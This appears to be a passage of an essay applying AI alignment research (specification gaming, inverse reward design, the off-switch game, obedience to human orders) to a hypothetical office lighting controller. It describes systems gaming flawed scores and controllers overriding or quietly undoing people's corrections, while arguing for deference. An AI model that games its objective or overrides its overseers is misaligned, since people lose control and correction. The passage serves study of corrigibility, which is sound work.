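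Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the stated objective plus an unstated remainder. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the remainder can do only limited good but unlimited harm. If the harm is limited and the good is not, either copying people or maximizing outright gives a better guarantee. A lamp's maximum output limits the harm, so the theoretical case for quantilizers is weaker in a building than for a powerful AI system.

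Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximized points made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people only on the hopping robot task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. For an office, imitation means the schedule a competent lighting designer would set by hand, and a quantilizer would have to beat that schedule to be worth installing.

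### Treating the written objective as evidence

A designer who writes the instruction "maximize melanopic EDI" has probably tried it on ordinary white lamps. There it makes the room brighter and perhaps a little cooler in color, much as an instruction to make the room bright and pleasant would. If somebody installs fixtures with eleven LED channels years later, the same instruction makes skin look gray and food look spoiled.

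Inverse reward design addresses this gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted, to be read in light of the situations she had in mind. Their model assumes that she is more likely to write a given objective if it leads to good behavior in those situations:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the behavior it produces in the tested situations)

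Here β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. Bayes' theorem inverts this relationship to give a probability for each possible true objective. Two objectives that would have produced the same behavior during testing are equally likely, unless the system had another reason to favor one. On the eleven-channel fixture, the designer's tests would give the controller no evidence of how she felt about unusual spectra.

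"Inverse Reward Design" illustrates its method with a robot whose designer, Alice, considered grass and dirt paths but not lava. A robot that follows her objective exactly as written drives through the lava. A robot using the method treats her tests as uninformative about lava, plans for the worst plausible objective, and goes around. It did so reliably when it had a simple indicator for each type of terrain. It did less well when a classifier first had to label the terrain as grass, dirt or target, because the robot then had to infer Alice's true objective from behavior planned on those labels instead of on the raw sensor readings.

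Cautious planning again raises the problem of choosing a zero point for reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan, such as maximizing the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path, or comparing each state with a baseline. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the best baseline was the average behavior from the tested situations. A lighting controller would therefore compare a new spectrum with those of the lamps the designer actually used, which seems sensible.

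Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot like this avoids good surprises along with bad ones, and would steer around a giant pot of gold. They suggest that it should ask the designer. Asking is more limited for circadian lighting, because a lighting designer may not know whether 1,000 lx is good for people, whereas Alice knows that she doesn't want her robot to melt in lava. The method can recover the parts of the lighting designer's objective that she left out, such as natural-looking food, but even a perfect reading of her intentions wouldn't answer the scientific question, which requires evidence about the occupants.

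### What a trial would be worth

If the controller could learn which hypothesis is true before choosing, it would pick B under the first, C under the second and A under the third. With equal credences, it would gain 3.33 units on average, compared with 2 from choosing B now. Perfect information is therefore worth up to 1.33 units.

A real trial answers a narrower question, and its value depends heavily on which question that is. Most trials of circadian lighting compare it with ordinary light to see whether it has any effect. In the invented office, a perfect answer to that question is worth only 0.33 units, because choosing B loses little if the lighting has no effect. A perfect answer to whether more light is better, which determines whether C beats B, is worth 1 unit. A building that has already decided to install moderately bright lamps would learn more from comparing 250 with 1,000 lx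 than from another comparison with ordinary light.

The trial's value also depends on its reliability. If it correctly shows whether more light is better 80% of the time, its value falls from 1 unit to 0.4. If it is right two thirds of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because neither result would change the choice of B.

That standard would be hard to meet in many buildings. The effect on sleepiness in the pooled daytime experiments is so small that a trial with separate groups would need hundreds of people to detect it. If the same people worked under both lights, and their average scores under the two correlated at 0.8, about 65 would be enough. An office of 40 would still be too small, but several offices running the same protocol could pool their results. Each schedule would have to run for at least a week, in random order, and the analysis would have to leave out the first few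 days because the previous schedule would still be affecting the body clock. Such a trial could measure reaction times, reported sleep and perhaps the timing of sleep on wrist monitors, but not an effect on disease over ten years.

The decision rules also differ on whether to run a trial. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes the expected result worse for someone who maximizes expected value and is certain to update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that people who give special weight to the worst case may rationally refuse free information, because evidence can mislead. In the office, a trial could wrongly favor C when light has no effect, and acting on that result would lose 4 units. A maximin planner would therefore stay at A and skip the trial. Minimizing regret tends to favor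 running the trial, and would justify giving up as much as 3 units for a perfect answer. This difference counts against maximin in a field where so much is still unknown.

#### Who may run the experiment

A building manager who could lawfully impose either of two lighting schedules has some grounds for comparing them in a trial without special permission. Imposing an untested schedule on everyone would expose more people to the same uncertainty and teach nobody anything. But this argument works only if informed specialists could reasonably recommend either schedule. A manager who already believes that one of them disturbs sleep can't use the need for evidence to justify imposing it.

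A trial also creates risks that the lamps alone don't. It collects records of sleep and reaction times, which an employer could use when deciding whom to promote. An outside group should therefore hold the individual data and give the employer only averages. Staff may feel unable to refuse when the request comes from their manager, and in an open-plan office a person who refuses still sits under the lamps. Offering a desk with fixed, conventional lighting would let people who refuse avoid them. The organizers should also decide before the trial starts which results would end it early, and publish what they find even if the expensive lamps had no effect.

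### Letting people overrule the controller

A person with a switch is another source of information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a mathematical argument that a machine unsure of its objective should want people to be able to stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. Switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so:

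value of deferring = average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do by deciding alone. Deferring is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, because the person blocks the action when U is negative and allows it when U is positive.

Suppose the controller proposes setting B to a manager who knows which hypothesis is true. She approves it in the first two cases and refuses if light does nothing. Deferring is then worth (5 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 2.33, compared with 2 for acting alone.

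#### When corrections carry no information

No such manager exists, so the result depends on how closely people's decisions track U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect person as someone who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

chance of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

A larger β means the person's decisions are less reliable. When β is 1, deferring to the person about setting B is worth 2.15, so the controller should still ask. When β is 3, deferring is worth 1.70, and the controller would do better to act alone. If the person's answer is unrelated to U, deferring is no better than flipping a coin. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

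*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that a robot can't always trust a person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Even a perfectly rational occupant can't help the controller if she can't perceive what the light is doing to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which studies this situation, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that if the person's observations add nothing to what the machine already knows, the machine loses nothing by never deferring. If instead the machine's observations add nothing to the person's, it loses nothing by always deferring.

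Usually the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant knows whether its file-deletion code is for old or new computers, but only the user knows which kind she has. Old code fails harmlessly on a new computer, but new code crashes an old one. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Giving the person more information doesn't always help, because in some of their games it makes the machine defer less.

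A lighting controller can divide its decisions on the same principle. When a decision depends on something only the occupant knows, such as a headache or a coming night shift, her correction is worth more than the controller's calculation. She has nothing to add about a change from one white spectrum to another that she can't see, so the controller has no informational reason to ask her about it.

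#### Why a controller should still err toward obeying

That conclusion assumes the controller knows which case it is in. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect person can do better than one that always obeys. When they gave the robot a faulty model, it disobeyed too often if the model left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more if the model included irrelevant extras.

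If a worker with a migraine dims the lamps at nine in the morning, a controller that models only the body clock has to treat this as a mistake about her circadian phase, and it may turn them up again. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err toward obedience while models remain unreliable. In their setup, a robot that uses a standard method of estimating preferences should nearly always obey a person's first order. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something. A lighting designer could use the same check and treat any early attempt by the controller to override people as a software fault.

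Neth argues that even occasional misunderstanding weakens the case for deferring. In his example, an assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants an expensive hotel. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking raises it to 40.5 if her answers are always accurate. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, asking is worse than booking right away. The assistant would still gain from hearing her answer if it could then decide for itself, but Neth calls this cold comfort. A controller that worked this way could collect complaints and still keep its own setting.

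People's claim to control the lighting in their own room does not depend only on how much their choices reveal about what is good for them. A worker who dims her desk lamp may be wrong about her body clock and still be entitled to dim it, just as she is entitled to drink coffee at five in the afternoon. The off-switch game leaves out this entitlement because it counts only the value of the outcome. A designer can add it as a fixed requirement that the software may not violate to raise its score. The switch should work at once, and the controller should not quietly undo the change ten minutes later.

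The occupant's autonomy matters even for changes in spectrum. She can't judge these by looking, so the argument from information fails, but she can still refuse to have them made on her behalf. Autonomy has limits. One person's bright lamp may cause glare for a neighbor, and some care home residents need someone else to decide for them, but neither limit justifies leaving the decision to the software.

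The building manager has to decide how much to hand over to a controller. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that trusting a system with every possible decision requires nearly perfect agreement with its values. Trusting it with a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement if it knows more than the person does or has better options available.

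They illustrate the balance with Alice, who can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she earns 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the values before deciding for her whether to open it, but he is as likely to overvalue every payoff by 4 as to undervalue it by 3. Across the twelve equally likely cases, his decisions earn her about 1.92 on average, so his better information doesn't quite make up for his different values.

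The case for leaving control to software can differ between lamps in the same office. Near the windows, a controller measures daylight more accurately than a person with a dimmer, and people can see at once if the brightness is wrong, so the manager can reasonably leave that dimming to the software. With a multi-channel fixture, the software can produce spectra that she could never set by hand. Some may be better than any ordinary lamp's and some worse, but no one in the room could tell her which kind the software had set.
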